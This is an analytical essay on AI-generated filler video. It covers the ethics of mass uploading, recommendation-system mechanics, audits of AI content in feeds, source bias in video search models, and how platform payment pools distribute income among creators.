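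The man is harder to excuse than the commuter because he repeats the act many times. Excusing each of his 18,250 uploads separately is like excusing each turn of the switch in the Bad Old Days. All the uploads are his, so we don't need a theory of group responsibility to see why that is wrong. The same goes for the managers who ordered 5,700 items a day from Demand Media's freelancers, although no freelancer wrote more than a tiny part of the total.

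Volume also matters in another way if each clip carries a small risk. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if the risk will recur a million times. Suppose each unchecked health tip has one chance in 10,000 of seriously hurting somebody. A person who posts 365 tips in a year has a 4% chance of hurting at least one viewer, while a person who posts 18,250 has an 84% chance. Each tip is equally careless, but the second person is taking a far greater risk with other people's health.

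Not everyone accepts Parfit's reasoning. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* describes a continuing debate over whether tiny harms to many people could ever be as wrong as a substantial harm to one. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses a dispute over his claim that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because of what a group does.

The sceptics have a point about filler. Parfit recommends in his draft that we imagine all the harm falling on one person, and the man's 10,000 hours would be about fourteen months of that person's life. This exercise is fair if so many people make filler that each viewer loses a great deal. If the man were the only one, his 10,000 hours would be spread over millions of swipes and nobody would be noticeably worse off. The exercise also leaves out the pleasure of the people who laughed at the cat, which counts in his favour.

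A prolific maker can be to blame for congestion if the harm clearly exceeds the enjoyment and he has good reason to know it, whether or not he uses AI.

### Work passed on to viewers

In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a Bluesky user's new definition of slop: "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". The user was complaining about a colleague who sent him raw chatbot output. Furze develops the idea in *The Effort Economy of Slop*, arguing that a writer who revises a sentence six times saves the reader trouble, while someone who sends unchecked AI text leaves the reader to find the errors and decide whether the text means anything. Furze distinguishes this imbalance between maker and audience from asymmetric effort, which compares one maker's work with another's.

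Cory Doctorow's complaint about "nonconsensual slopping" is a severe version of the same point. Pluralistic's *No one wants to read your AI slop* (2026) describes someone who disagrees with an article but can't rebut it, so they ask a chatbot for a rebuttal and email the result to the article's author. The sender doesn't understand the subject well enough to check the text, so only the stranger who receives it can check it.

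The complaint fits some videos much better than others. Nobody has to check a cat clip, and a bored viewer can leave after two seconds. A generated report that Walmart is closing hundreds of stores is more like the email, because viewers must either check it or risk believing something false. Human filler can also shift work to its audience. A reader could spend an afternoon following Demand's instructions for butterfly cakes before finding out that the writer had never made one.

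Comparing the maker's effort with the viewers' is an unreliable way to define slop. If we add up the time of all viewers, almost every popular video is slop, since 10,000 people watching the woman's fifteen-second clip spend nearly 42 hours on it and she spent an afternoon. If we count one viewer at a time, the man's clip passes the test, because he spent longer on his sentence than any viewer spends watching. A doorbell camera's automatic recording fails, although it involves no AI. Furze accepts that the test applies with or without AI, but argues that AI makes it much easier to fail without noticing. That seems right for an automated channel, where the owner may spend less time on a video than a single viewer does.

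### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Cheap content might also narrow what people know. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members can learn in the traditional way, which draws on the full range of knowledge, or use AI, which is cheaper but tends to return typical knowledge. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent samples, so unusual knowledge disappears from that picture if nobody learns in the traditional way.

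Peterson measures how far this picture is from the truth on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI has no price advantage, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper.

These numbers depend on what Peterson assumes about AI's output and about how quickly people notice that rare knowledge is worth having. The MINT Lab review objects that figures such as the 20% discount need evidence. A more recent model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), leads to a similar warning for a different reason. In the model, people who learn something for themselves also add to what everyone knows, and AI gives them less reason to learn. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that this kind of knowledge-collapse result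 depends on how strongly people cut back their own effort, which the model doesn't measure, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

This harm is also hard to attribute to AI-made videos in particular. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand. The article narrows the range of opinion as much as a generated one would, and no AI detector would flag it. Similar narrowing happens without any AI when everyone relies on Google's top results, although AI makes it much easier to flood the internet with copies. These models also all concern knowledge, so they may apply to history or repair videos, but not to videos that teach nothing, such as one of a cat knocking a glass off a counter.

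### Whether good filters make volume harmless

Defenders of AI filler can reply that nobody has to look at most of it. People still use email because providers learned to filter out spam, and a video that no feed recommends wastes hardly anyone's time. Zhang and Zhang's equation supports this reply. If a filter keeps 99% of the clutter away from viewers, η falls from 1 to 0.01, and 1,000 items impose the same penalty as ten unfiltered items, 2.40.

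A filter has to keep improving as the volume of filler grows. Suppose there are ten pieces of filler for every good video, and a filter removes 99% of the filler and 1% of the good videos. About 9% of what gets through is filler. If there are 1,000 pieces of filler for every good video, the same filter lets through about ten for each good one, and the share rises to 91%. To get back to 9%, it would have to remove 99.99% of the filler. The platform could make the filter stricter, but it would then probably remove more good videos as well, and human creators who stay off camera already complain that this happens to theirs.

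A platform only has to find a few dozen good videos for each person and can ignore the rest, which makes filtering easier. But makers who produce thousands of videos will sometimes get one that scores well by luck, and they can then copy it. Filtering also helps viewers only if the platform designs the filter to find what they value, which may differ from what keeps them watching.

Zhang and Zhang suggest letting people prove that they are human, so that viewers could avoid the penalty by watching only verified accounts. This would work perfectly in their model, because human-made filler causes no congestion there. On a real platform, verified accounts could still post filler, since people like Demand Media's freelancers would all qualify.

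Viewers can do some of the filtering themselves. Scientific American describes a centuries-long pattern of audiences adapting to each new flood of cheap material. People learn to recognise a flat synthetic voice and swipe away at once, but they also swipe past honest videos that use one, and they have to learn again when the voices improve.

### When more of the same becomes something different

Nishal and colleagues argue that the quantity of slop makes it a case of "a difference in degree becoming a difference in kind". A smooth rise in congestion can cause a sudden change in what people do, even though each extra clip in the table above matters less than the last. Suppose a viewer would get a benefit of 5 from her favourite videos without clutter, and β and η are again 1. She stays when there are 147 pieces of filler, because the penalty is just under 5, but leaves when there are 148,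 because it is just over 5, although the last clip was no worse than the others. If enough viewers leave, good makers lose their audience and may leave too, which makes the feed worse for everyone who remains.

Checking can break down in the same way. Suppose two volunteers run a small site for toddlers' videos and watch every upload before it appears. They can manage 100 clips a day. If 5,000 arrive, they have to close the site to new makers or let clips through unwatched, in which case parents can no longer assume that an adult has seen what their child is watching. The difference in kind is between a site that can check its videos and one that can't. Five thousand clips filmed by hand would do the same damage, but they would take thousands of people to make, whereas a hundred channels working at JoJo Funland's top rate could supply 5,000 generated clips every day.

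## How recommendation systems select and spread filler

How much congestion the man's 18,250 cat clips cause depends on the software that chooses which videos people see. If that software doesn't factor in how videos are made, each of his clips should do about as well as one of the woman's. He can still reach far more people than she does because he posts fifty clips a day to her one.

### What happens to a new upload

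A new video has no record of views or likes, so ranking software has little to judge it by. If platforms did nothing about this, videos that were already popular would get nearly all the recommendations. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, describe how they and other Google engineers gave new uploads a trial on a large platform that the paper doesn't name. Their system reserves one place among each user's recommendations for a video that is new or has had little response, and fills it in four steps:

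1. It compares a summary of what the user has watched with a summary of what each new video contains, and picks the 50 closest matches.
2. It drops any video that enough people have already watched, because that video can now compete for the ordinary places.
3. A quick scoring program cuts the rest to ten, using early viewers' responses.
4. The platform's main ranking model, which is slower but more accurate, chooses one of the ten.

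In the third step, the program estimates how likely people are to click on the video and stay for at least ten seconds. If the platform has offered the video n times and x people have clicked and stayed, the estimate is a range of plausible rates,

r ~ Beta(α + x, β + n − x)

with an average of (α + x)/(α + β + n). The engineers set α and β from the record of other new videos. Suppose α is 5 and β is 95, so that every clip starts with an average of 5%. If 20 of the first 100 people click and stay, the average rises to 12.5%. If only one does, it falls to 3%. The program then draws a random rate from each clip's range and keeps the ten clips with the highest draws. A clip that few people have seen has a wide range, so it sometimes gets another trial even though its average is ordinary.

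This formula doesn't use whether AI made the clip as an input. But the comparison in the first step might favour or penalise AI clips if it picks up a visual trait they share.

YouTube Shorts also tries out new clips. Todd Sherman, who led the Shorts product, said that the algorithm sometimes finds a "seed audience" for a new clip, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* (2023). The clip may then get much more traffic or taper off, depending on how those people respond. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a similar process. Each clip starts with about 100 showings, moves up to about 500 if enough people keep watching, and goes viral only if most viewers finish it and responses come quickly. The researchers chose those numbers for a simulation, so real platforms may use different ones.

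A clip that passes its trial competes with everything else. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* explains how Facebook ranks its short videos. A simple model first narrows the candidates to between 10 and 100. Larger models then predict how long the user will watch each one and whether they will finish it, like it, hide it or go on to watch another. The system combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring reels first. Meta's list of signals includes the reel's author, its length and how many other people watched it to the end. It doesn't include whether AI generated the reel, but Meta lists only some of the signals it uses.

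Someone also has to decide how much weight each prediction gets, such as whether a predicted like counts for more than a predicted minute of watching. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users where these weights depend on the company's business goals.

The user's response then affects later recommendations, both for that user and for others. YouTube compares people with similar habits, so someone who watches the ginger cat melodrama to the end may slightly raise the chance that similar viewers see it. Feeds also test material on users who have shown no interest in it, so a person who has never watched a cat video can still get one. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that only 30% to 50% of TikTok's main feed matches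 a user's known interests.

### Why prolific makers get more hits

Suppose each upload has one chance in 1,000 of becoming a hit, whoever made it, and that the result of one upload doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one hit in n uploads is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Rate of uploading | Uploads in 30 days | Chance of at least one hit | Average number of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four a month | 4 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
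| One a day | 30 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 50 a day (JoJo Funland's top rate) | 1,500 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 5,700 a day (Demand Media in 2010) | 171,000 | Almost 100% | 171 |

The software treats every clip in this table identically, yet the maker with 50 uploads a day is nearly 200 times as likely to get a hit as the maker with four a month. The low-volume maker would need a 31% chance of success per clip to match the other's 78% chance of a hit. Even if poor quality cut each mass-produced clip's chance to one in 10,000, the high-volume maker would keep the advantage, with a 14% chance of a hit from 1,500 uploads.

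Demand Media's row shows that the advantage comes from volume, not AI. People who sell advice on making AI filler also recommend volume. A speaker in a Brookings (2026) discussion describes YouTubers who recommend AI-generated nursery rhymes and alphabet videos: "Just make them at scale and something will trend".

A maker loses very little on clips that fail, but other people have to sit through them. If each clip gets 100 trial showings, as in the simulation, 1,500 clips take 150,000 showings a month. At two seconds a showing, viewers spend 83 hours on them, compared with 13 minutes on the clips of the maker who uploads four.

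Trials can also become less reliable as uploads increase. Suppose a platform divides a million trial showings a day equally among its new clips, and 5% of viewers would respond well to a particular clip. With 10,000 new clips a day, each gets 100 showings, and the chance that nobody responds well to that clip is below 1%. With 100,000 new clips, each gets ten showings, and the chance rises to 60%. The platform would then stop recommending many good clips by chance, including plenty made by people.

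Some platforms favour recent videos, which gives frequent uploaders a further advantage. According to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels*, a software update made Facebook recommend 50% more videos from the previous 24 hours. Someone who uploads fifty clips a day always has videos less than a day old, while someone who uploads four a month has one on only about four days of the month.

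Still, there are good reasons to favour new videos. Wang and colleagues tested their reserved place for a month, dividing both users and videos into separate groups so that videos helped by the trial couldn't also appear in the comparison group. With the reserved place, 7.2% more videos got over 1,000 showings a day, and people spent 5.5% more time watching small creators, while total viewing time fell by only 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more, and the increase grew during the month. In 2023 most of those extra uploads presumably took a fair amount of work, but a creator with a video generator can respond to the same encouragement with hundreds of clips.

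### When one upload affects the next

The 78% figure is based on the assumption that uploads succeed or fail independently. YouTube's advice to creators partly supports this: the algorithm uses fresh data for each video instead of relying on past results. But on the same page, YouTube warns that frequently posting videos that don't appeal to viewers can hurt a channel over time. In a separate list of answers, YouTube says a channel's views can fall when viewers stop watching most of the videos it recommends to them. Sherman likewise said that posting many low-quality clips can count against a creator, and that deleting a clip and uploading it again may get it labelled as spam.

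When a maker posts many bad clips, the later ones may therefore be less likely to be recommended than the first. The maker can open another channel, but it will start with no subscribers.

Near-duplicate clips give their maker fewer independent chances of a hit. If the 1,500 clips are slight variations on ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the maker has ten chances instead of 1,500, and the probability of a hit falls from 78% to 1%.

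On the other hand, a maker who finds an idea that works can copy it. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, which has had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos. Many of them are variations on the same set-up, but the repetition hasn't stopped it from drawing viewers. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel, has had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million each, so an AI channel can succeed without uploading fifty clips a day. Kapwing found both by looking at channels that were already trending, so they don't show how often makers of AI filler fail.

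YouTube says its own analyses found no correlation between growth in views and the time between uploads. If that means frequent uploaders do no better with each video, they can still get more total views because they have more videos.

### How much AI video feeds contain

The New York Times examined what YouTube recommends to young children in an article published by The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They checked more than 1,000 videos by eye and with AI-detection software.

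In one session, after a CoComelon video, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The article gives no percentage for the full sample of 1,000 videos, although people often repeat the 40% figure as if it described all of them. If the clips lasted 15 to 30 seconds each, a session would contain only 30 to 60 of them, so a few more or fewer AI clips would noticeably change the percentage.

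Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools and gets publicity from its research, opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed it. It found no slop in the first 16 but classed 104 of the 500 (21%) as AI-generated. Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, using data from May 2026, and counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. Kapwing concludes that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but the tests were seven months apart, when AI video was spreading quickly, so the date may explain part of the difference.

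The word "slop" is also misleading here. Kapwing defines it as careless, low-quality content, but in the TikTok test it counted any video with obvious AI visuals. It would therefore have counted a carefully made AI animation and missed a well-disguised AI clip.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a study by the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland. The group used search results rather than feeds because feeds depend heavily on each user's past activity. On TikTok, about a quarter of the results contained AI imagery, and accounts that specialise in automated production had posted more than 80% of those. Instagram had far fewer AI posts, with 13 among its top results.

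| Audit | What it examined | Share with AI visuals |
|---|---|---|
| The Star | YouTube Shorts in one 15-minute session after a children's video | Over 40% |
| Kapwing | First 500 YouTube Shorts on one new account, October 2025 | 21% |
| Kapwing | First 500 TikTok videos on one new account, May 2026 | 59% |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | Top TikTok search results for 13 hashtags, June 2025 | About 25% |

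None of these figures describes what a typical user sees. A new account has no history, so the platform relies on popular videos and guesses about the user's interests. One account is also a very small sample, even if the tester scrolls through 500 videos, because the response to each video affects which ones come next. A tester who lingers on a strange clip to decide whether AI made it may cause the platform to recommend more like it.

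The amount of AI video also varies widely by subject. Kapwing examined 10,742 videos from popular TikTok hashtags and classified 57.4% of the children's videos as AI slop, compared with 35% in science and education, 1.6% in fitness and 1.3% in fashion. Children's cartoons don't need real subjects, but people who watch fitness and fashion videos probably want to see real bodies. Someone who follows dressmakers may therefore see almost no AI video in their feed.

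To find out whether ranking software favours AI video, researchers would have to compare AI's share of the feed with its share of new uploads. If 59% of uploads came from AI, its 59% share of TikTok's feed would simply reflect them, but if only 20% did, something in the selection would be roughly tripling AI's share. Kapwing reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but AI's share can't be calculated from that number without the total. In the YouTube report, Kapwing concedes that only Google can say whether the algorithm or the supply explains the result.

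We can also learn little about human filler from these audits, because they mostly count only AI video. Kapwing's YouTube test is a partial exception. It classed 165 of the 500 clips as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, whether or not AI made it. Kapwing identified only 104 clips as AI-generated, so at least 61 of the brainrot clips, more than a third, were apparently made without AI.

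Syeda Jaria Hassan, who makes AI videos and runs the channel Suno Kids TV from Sargodha, Pakistan, made a version of the equivalence claim to the Times. When asked about distracting effects, she said that television and other children's YouTube channels also rely on them heavily.

### Whether ranking models prefer AI video

Ranking software could also favour an AI video over an equally good human-made one because it came from a generator, which researchers call source bias. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in video search in *Generative Ghost*. They generated a counterpart for each of 1,000 real videos from a written description of its content. Then they mixed the two sets, searched using descriptions, and recorded how three search models ranked the results. The table shows how often the matching real video or its AI counterpart came first, with counterparts from two generators.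 In the remaining searches, another video came first.

| Search model | CogVideoX: real first | CogVideoX: AI first | OpenSora: real first | OpenSora: AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpro | 10.1% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 24.5% |
| Frozen in Time | 6.9% | 23.8% | 8.9% | 25.5% |
| InternVideo | 19.6% | 27.6% | 27.4% | 22.5% |

Two of the models ranked the AI video first more than twice as often as the real one. InternVideo, the most accurate, also ranked AI videos first more often with one generator, but by a smaller margin, and ranked real videos first more often with the other. It also ranked real videos first more often in two further tests, in which the generator started from a frame or the first half of the real video.

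Part of the preference has an innocent explanation. The AI clips were generated from the same captions that describe the real videos, so they may illustrate those words more closely. A person who filmed a scene to match a popular search phrase would have a similar advantage, and Demand Media planned its articles in much the same way. Gao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how the videos would have ranked on their match to the words alone. After the correction, Alpro and Frozen in Time still favoured AI videos for first place. But over the whole list of results for the CogVideoX clips, Alpro's preference almost vanished, while Frozen in Time's remained.

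Gao and colleagues also found that replacing 20% of the real videos used to train a search model with AI counterparts made the model favour AI video more than it did after training on real videos alone. If platforms train their software on whatever people upload, a growing supply of AI video could therefore strengthen the bias. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, cites another study that found this kind of amplification in recommendation systems.

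Engineers can also reverse the bias. After Gao and colleagues trained InternVideo to rank real videos higher, it put the real video first in 41.2% of searches and its AI-generated counterpart first in none.

If feeds had a strong source bias, the man's cat clip would reach more people than the woman's even though viewers enjoyed both equally. The two clips would then have different economic effects, which would count against the equivalence claim even when comparing single videos. But the experiment tested search models, which match videos to words, whereas feeds predict what people will watch. It also used old generators, which produced low-resolution clips of about four to eight seconds. The experiment doesn't show that feeds have a source bias, but it is a good reason for platforms to test for one.

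Ranking can also work against AI filler. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. This would disadvantage most AI filler, but also human creators who narrate over screen recordings.

### Facebook's defence of its feed

Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, told CNET that the feed gives users what interests them, according to DeKraker's *Why AI Has Taken Over Your Facebook Feed*. He said that someone who likes a piece of content that "happens to be AI-generated" will get more of that kind, and that if they signal that they don't want it, the algorithm will "make sure we don't show you more of that". Similarly, Kapwing quotes YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, as telling *Wired* that being 75% AI-generated rather than 5% doesn't make a video "any better or worse".

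According to Chawla, the feed treats AI and human filler alike, and people who see a lot of AI filler have shown that they want it. The first claim fits Meta's description of its ranking, but the second can't explain why TikTok showed Kapwing's new account a slop video first, before the account had any viewing history. Facebook may treat new users differently, but every feed has to offer something before anyone can respond to it. People can watch only what a feed offers, and the software then treats what they watched as evidence of their taste. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "strong feedback loop" that makes popular videos more popular.

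### What "Not interested" buttons do

Chawla's defence also depends on whether users can get rid of AI filler once they have seen it. Li and Banks cite research suggesting that "Not interested" buttons often do little, but a newer TikTok experiment is more encouraging. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated phones. Each account searched for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 videos about it, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed.

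The researchers then copied each account with its feed history and had the copies behave differently. One copy skipped videos on the topic within two seconds. Another watched them and then marked them "Not interested". Both got fewer videos on the topic, and marking them usually worked better than skipping, even though those accounts had watched the videos first.

In the last stage, some copies stopped objecting and began watching the topic again. Many soon had feeds full of it, more often when the topic was cooking or fitness than when it was betting. Chawla's explanation would predict this, since the copies had shown renewed interest, but it is a problem for someone trying to break a habit. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

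The experiment concerned topics, and being AI-generated isn't a topic. If a viewer presses "Not interested" on the man's clip, the software may recommend fewer cat videos, so someone who loves cats but dislikes AI could see fewer of the woman's clips too. Meta's page suggests that this could happen on Facebook, since the signals it lists for predicting whether someone will hide a reel include its topic and author but not whether it was made with AI. DeKraker also mentions a "Show fewer from this creator" option, which avoids this problem but covers only one creator at a time. Under Meta's *User Control*, people can enter topics they want more or less of through features called "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo."

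A more direct control would let users choose how much AI content they see. The Star reports that Pinterest offers one and that TikTok was testing something similar. Such a control works only if the platform can tell which videos are AI-generated. Only about half of the AI content that AI Forensics found in TikTok's search results was labeled, so a TikTok control that relied on those labels alone would miss the rest.

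### Engagement and what people value

Even a feed that responds perfectly to behaviour can recommend videos that people don't value. The Times describes an AI version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. An adult might watch to the end just to find out what was going on and then regret it, but the view would still count as a success under engagement ranking.

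Suppose 80% of viewers finish the horse video and 10% are glad they watched it, while 50% finish a sewing-machine repair video and 45% are glad. A feed that ranks by completion alone puts the horse first. If it instead adds w times the share who were glad, the scores are

horse: 0.80 + 0.10w

sewing machine: 0.50 + 0.45w

The repair video comes first only if w, the weight the platform gives to satisfaction, is more than about 0.86, whether AI or a person drew the horse.

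Angry responses cause a similar problem. The BBC's Joe Tidy, quoted by Kapwing, says comments complaining about AI often get far more likes than the post itself. If the software counts all comments as engagement regardless of content, people who write "AI slop" under a video may help it spread.

Platforms know that engagement is an imperfect measure. Fortune quotes Meta's admission that the Facebook feed "doesn't always serve up fresh, engaging posts that you consistently enjoy". YouTube lists surveys that ask viewers to rate videos among the signals it uses, because it wants to understand satisfaction and "not just watch time", but it doesn't say how much these ratings count.

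People also sometimes value what they watch idly. Someone who swipes through cat videos after a long shift may have no higher purpose and no regrets afterwards. The gap between engagement and value therefore doesn't justify removing every trivial video, but it weakens the claim that a large audience proves people want filler, whether people or AI made it.

### YouTube's survey about slop

In June 2026, Constantin reported that YouTube was testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. This has an advantage over ranking by watch time, since someone can finish a video and still give it a terrible rating.

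Constantin also reports doubts about the survey's accuracy. If viewers rate a video as slop partly because they think AI made it, their mistakes will affect human creators. In a feed of 20 AI clips and 80 human-made ones, viewers who made mistakes as often as Liang's reviewers did with crisis footage would flag about 12 AI clips and 18 human-made ones. More ratings would even out random mistakes, but they wouldn't help a human narrator whose flat voice sounds synthetic to nearly everyone.

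Some people also worry that Google could use the answers to train its own video models. That might produce better videos, or equally empty ones that viewers are slower to recognise.

YouTube could avoid guesswork about whether a video is AI-generated by asking viewers only whether it was worth watching, as its ordinary satisfaction surveys more or less do. A dull human-made clip would get the same low rating as a dull generated one. Neither this kind of survey nor one that asks about AI would work for toddlers' videos unless a parent had been watching too.

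## Who earns from filler and who loses income

A video's maker may already have earned money from a view by the time the viewer rates the video as slop. The money comes from advertisers, but another maker might have earned it if the viewer had watched something else. Whether AI and human filler are economically equivalent therefore depends partly on whether AI filler takes more income from other makers than human filler with the same number of views. That varies with how platforms calculate payments.

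### How the main programmes pay

YouTube pays for long videos and Shorts in different ways. For a long video, it pays the creator 55% of the net revenue from the adverts on that video. Another creator's success doesn't change that amount unless it draws viewers away.

Adverts in the Shorts feed run between clips, so they don't belong to any particular one. YouTube therefore uses a payment pool, a sum of advertising money that it divides among makers in proportion to their views. YouTube describes four steps:

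1. It adds up a month's revenue from adverts between Shorts.
2. It sets aside money for music. If a clip uses one track, half of the revenue linked to its views pays for music, and if it uses two tracks, two-thirds does.
3. It divides what is left among paid makers, country by country, according to their share of "engaged views".
4. It pays each maker 45% of the amount allocated to them.

For each country, then,

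payment = 0.45 × pool × (maker's views ÷ all paid makers' views)

In YouTube's hypothetical example, 100 million views bring in £100,000, and a fifth of the clips use one track. £10,000 goes to music licensing, which leaves a pool of £90,000. A maker with a million views is allocated 1% of the pool, or £900, and receives 45% of that, or £405.

This formula doesn't include a clip's length or how it was made. Suppose viewers spend a million minutes on one-minute videos and another million on ten-second clips, and watch everything to the end. The ten-second clips get six million views and the one-minute videos get one million, so the makers of the ten-second clips receive 86% of the pool for the same total viewing time. That favours anyone who makes very short filler, with or without AI.

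From February 2027, makers will receive a share of the Shorts pool in a given month only if they had at least 10 million qualified views in the previous 90 days. YouTube says the change is unlikely to affect people who already earn a lot from Shorts. Someone who uploads 50 clips a day can reach 10 million with about 2,200 views per clip, while someone who uploads one a day needs about 111,000. PPC Land, a marketing news site, expects the paid group to shrink and become more dominated by high-volume producers. It quotes a college student who lives on YouTube income and worries about falling below the threshold.

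Neither of the fifteen-second cat clips would earn anything from TikTok's main programme, which pays only for videos longer than a minute. According to TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024), makers must also be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers. TikTok multiplies a video's qualified views by a rate that depends on originality, how long people watch, how well the video matches popular searches, how many people respond, and the value of the adverts they see. A TikTok help page says the rate also depends on where the maker lives and where people watch, and that views under five seconds don't count. Make Influence's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* (2026) lists the same main factors and says the programme operates in only a few countries.

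TikTok says this formula doesn't favour accounts with "an excessive amount of videos". Storrito, a company that sells social-media tools, says in *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* that TikTok now bars fully AI-generated videos from the programme. TikTok's 2024 announcement doesn't mention AI.

Facebook's formula is the hardest to examine. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) explains that Meta doesn't disclose how it calculates payments, though makers, who join by invitation, can see roughly what they earn per thousand qualified views. Social Media Today reports that Meta doesn't count repeat views or views shorter than five seconds. Facebook (2026) says it paid makers nearly $3 billion in 2025, 60% of it for short videos.

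Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) adds guaranteed pay for established creators who want to build an audience on Facebook. They must post at least 15 short videos a month, and AI-generated clips they have already posted on other platforms can qualify, The Keyword reports.

### Why a clip that usually fails can be worth making

These formulas also leave out the cost of making a clip. As the comparison with Demand Media's $30 videos showed, cheap production can make it worth publishing clips that rarely succeed. It also affects who can stay in business as competition grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hit pays its maker $500, one upload in 1,000 becomes a hit, and the rest earn nothing.

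| | Human-made video | AI video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one upload | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Average income from one upload | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Average profit or loss | −$19.50 | +$0.30 |
| Uploads per hit at which the maker breaks even | 25 | 2,500 |

The last row shows what could happen as more people make videos. If viewers have time for a limited number of hits, each new maker lowers everyone's odds. People who spend $20 a video will stop once fewer than one in 25 is a hit, while people who spend 20 cents can continue until only one in 2,500 is. At that point, the average maker of AI filler only breaks even.

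The cost of making a video matters here, whatever the reason for it. The woman who films her cat spends no money, so if she enjoys it, she has reason to continue however small her chance of a hit. People who re-upload popular clips can also keep their costs to pennies without AI, although YouTube doesn't pay for unedited copies. A careful human maker can make a profit by having a better chance of a hit. If each video costs $20 and one in 20 becomes a hit, the average video brings in $25, a profit of $5.

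Still, most people who want to produce new video every day can't get anywhere near 20 cents without a generator. This is a real economic difference between AI and human filler, but it helps explain only how many clips people find worth making, not how much damage a clip does to other makers once it has an audience.

### How filler dilutes a payment pool

To see that damage, suppose a pool of $1,000,000 pays other makers for 100 million views, or $10 per thousand. Filler videos then get 25 million views. These numbers are also invented and leave out the platform's share.

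| What happens | Pool | Other makers' views | Other makers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | $1,000,000 | 100 million | $1,000,000 |
| People watch filler as well, and the pool stays fixed | $1,000,000 | 100 million | $800,000 |
| People watch filler instead, and the pool stays fixed | $1,000,000 | 75 million | $750,000 |
| People watch filler as well, and the pool grows in step | $1,250,000 | 100 million | $1,000,000 |
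| People watch filler instead, and its makers are unpaid | $750,000 | 75 million | $750,000 |

In the second row, a maker with a million views keeps all of them but earns $8,000 instead of $10,000. In the third row, the average maker still earns the old rate but loses a quarter of their views.

The figures in this table don't depend on how people made the filler. Other makers lose the same amount whether the 25 million views go to films of a hydraulic press, AI-generated cats or a brilliant new documentary series. Dilution is a weak complaint by itself, because every popular newcomer causes it. The complaint is stronger when viewers get little in return, which can be true of both human-made and AI-generated filler.

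TikTok's first payment scheme, the Creator Fund, shows that human-made videos can reduce what others earn per view from a shared fund. In early 2022, before AI video was common, the video maker Hank Green complained that pay per view was falling as more people joined, because TikTok had set the fund's size without regard to how much people watched. Fortune (2023) quotes a sketch comedian who averaged two million views a month for more than two years and made "a couple hundred bucks" in total. Even if he had earned all of it from one month's views, that would be about ten cents per thousand.

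YouTube's pool is different because it grows with advertising. If people watch filler in addition to their usual videos, they also see more adverts, so the fourth row is probably closer to the truth than the second. The pool may not grow in proportion to viewing, since advertisers might pay less to appear among filler. The bigger worry for human makers is that viewers have limited free time, so filler may replace other videos and bring in no extra money.

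The last row follows from YouTube's rules on clips whose makers aren't eligible for payment. YouTube keeps the revenue linked to these clips or spends it on music, so none of it enters the pool. If YouTube stops paying a filler channel but people keep watching it, other makers get none of the money back. They gain only if viewers return to them, perhaps because the unpaid maker stops posting.

The same rule makes it hard to predict who will benefit from the new 10-million-view threshold. PPC Land says that removing small channels will divide the same pool among fewer makers. But if YouTube treats those channels like other ineligible ones, the revenue linked to their views will also leave the pool, and the remaining makers will receive no more than before.

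### Evidence that AI takes work from people

The best evidence of displacement comes from markets for writing and pictures. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for small jobs. They compared occupations that ChatGPT could easily affect, such as copywriting, with less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than they otherwise would have. Those with strong records were not protected, which is evidence against the prediction in Zhang and Zhang's model that AI will drive out middling creators but not the best ones.

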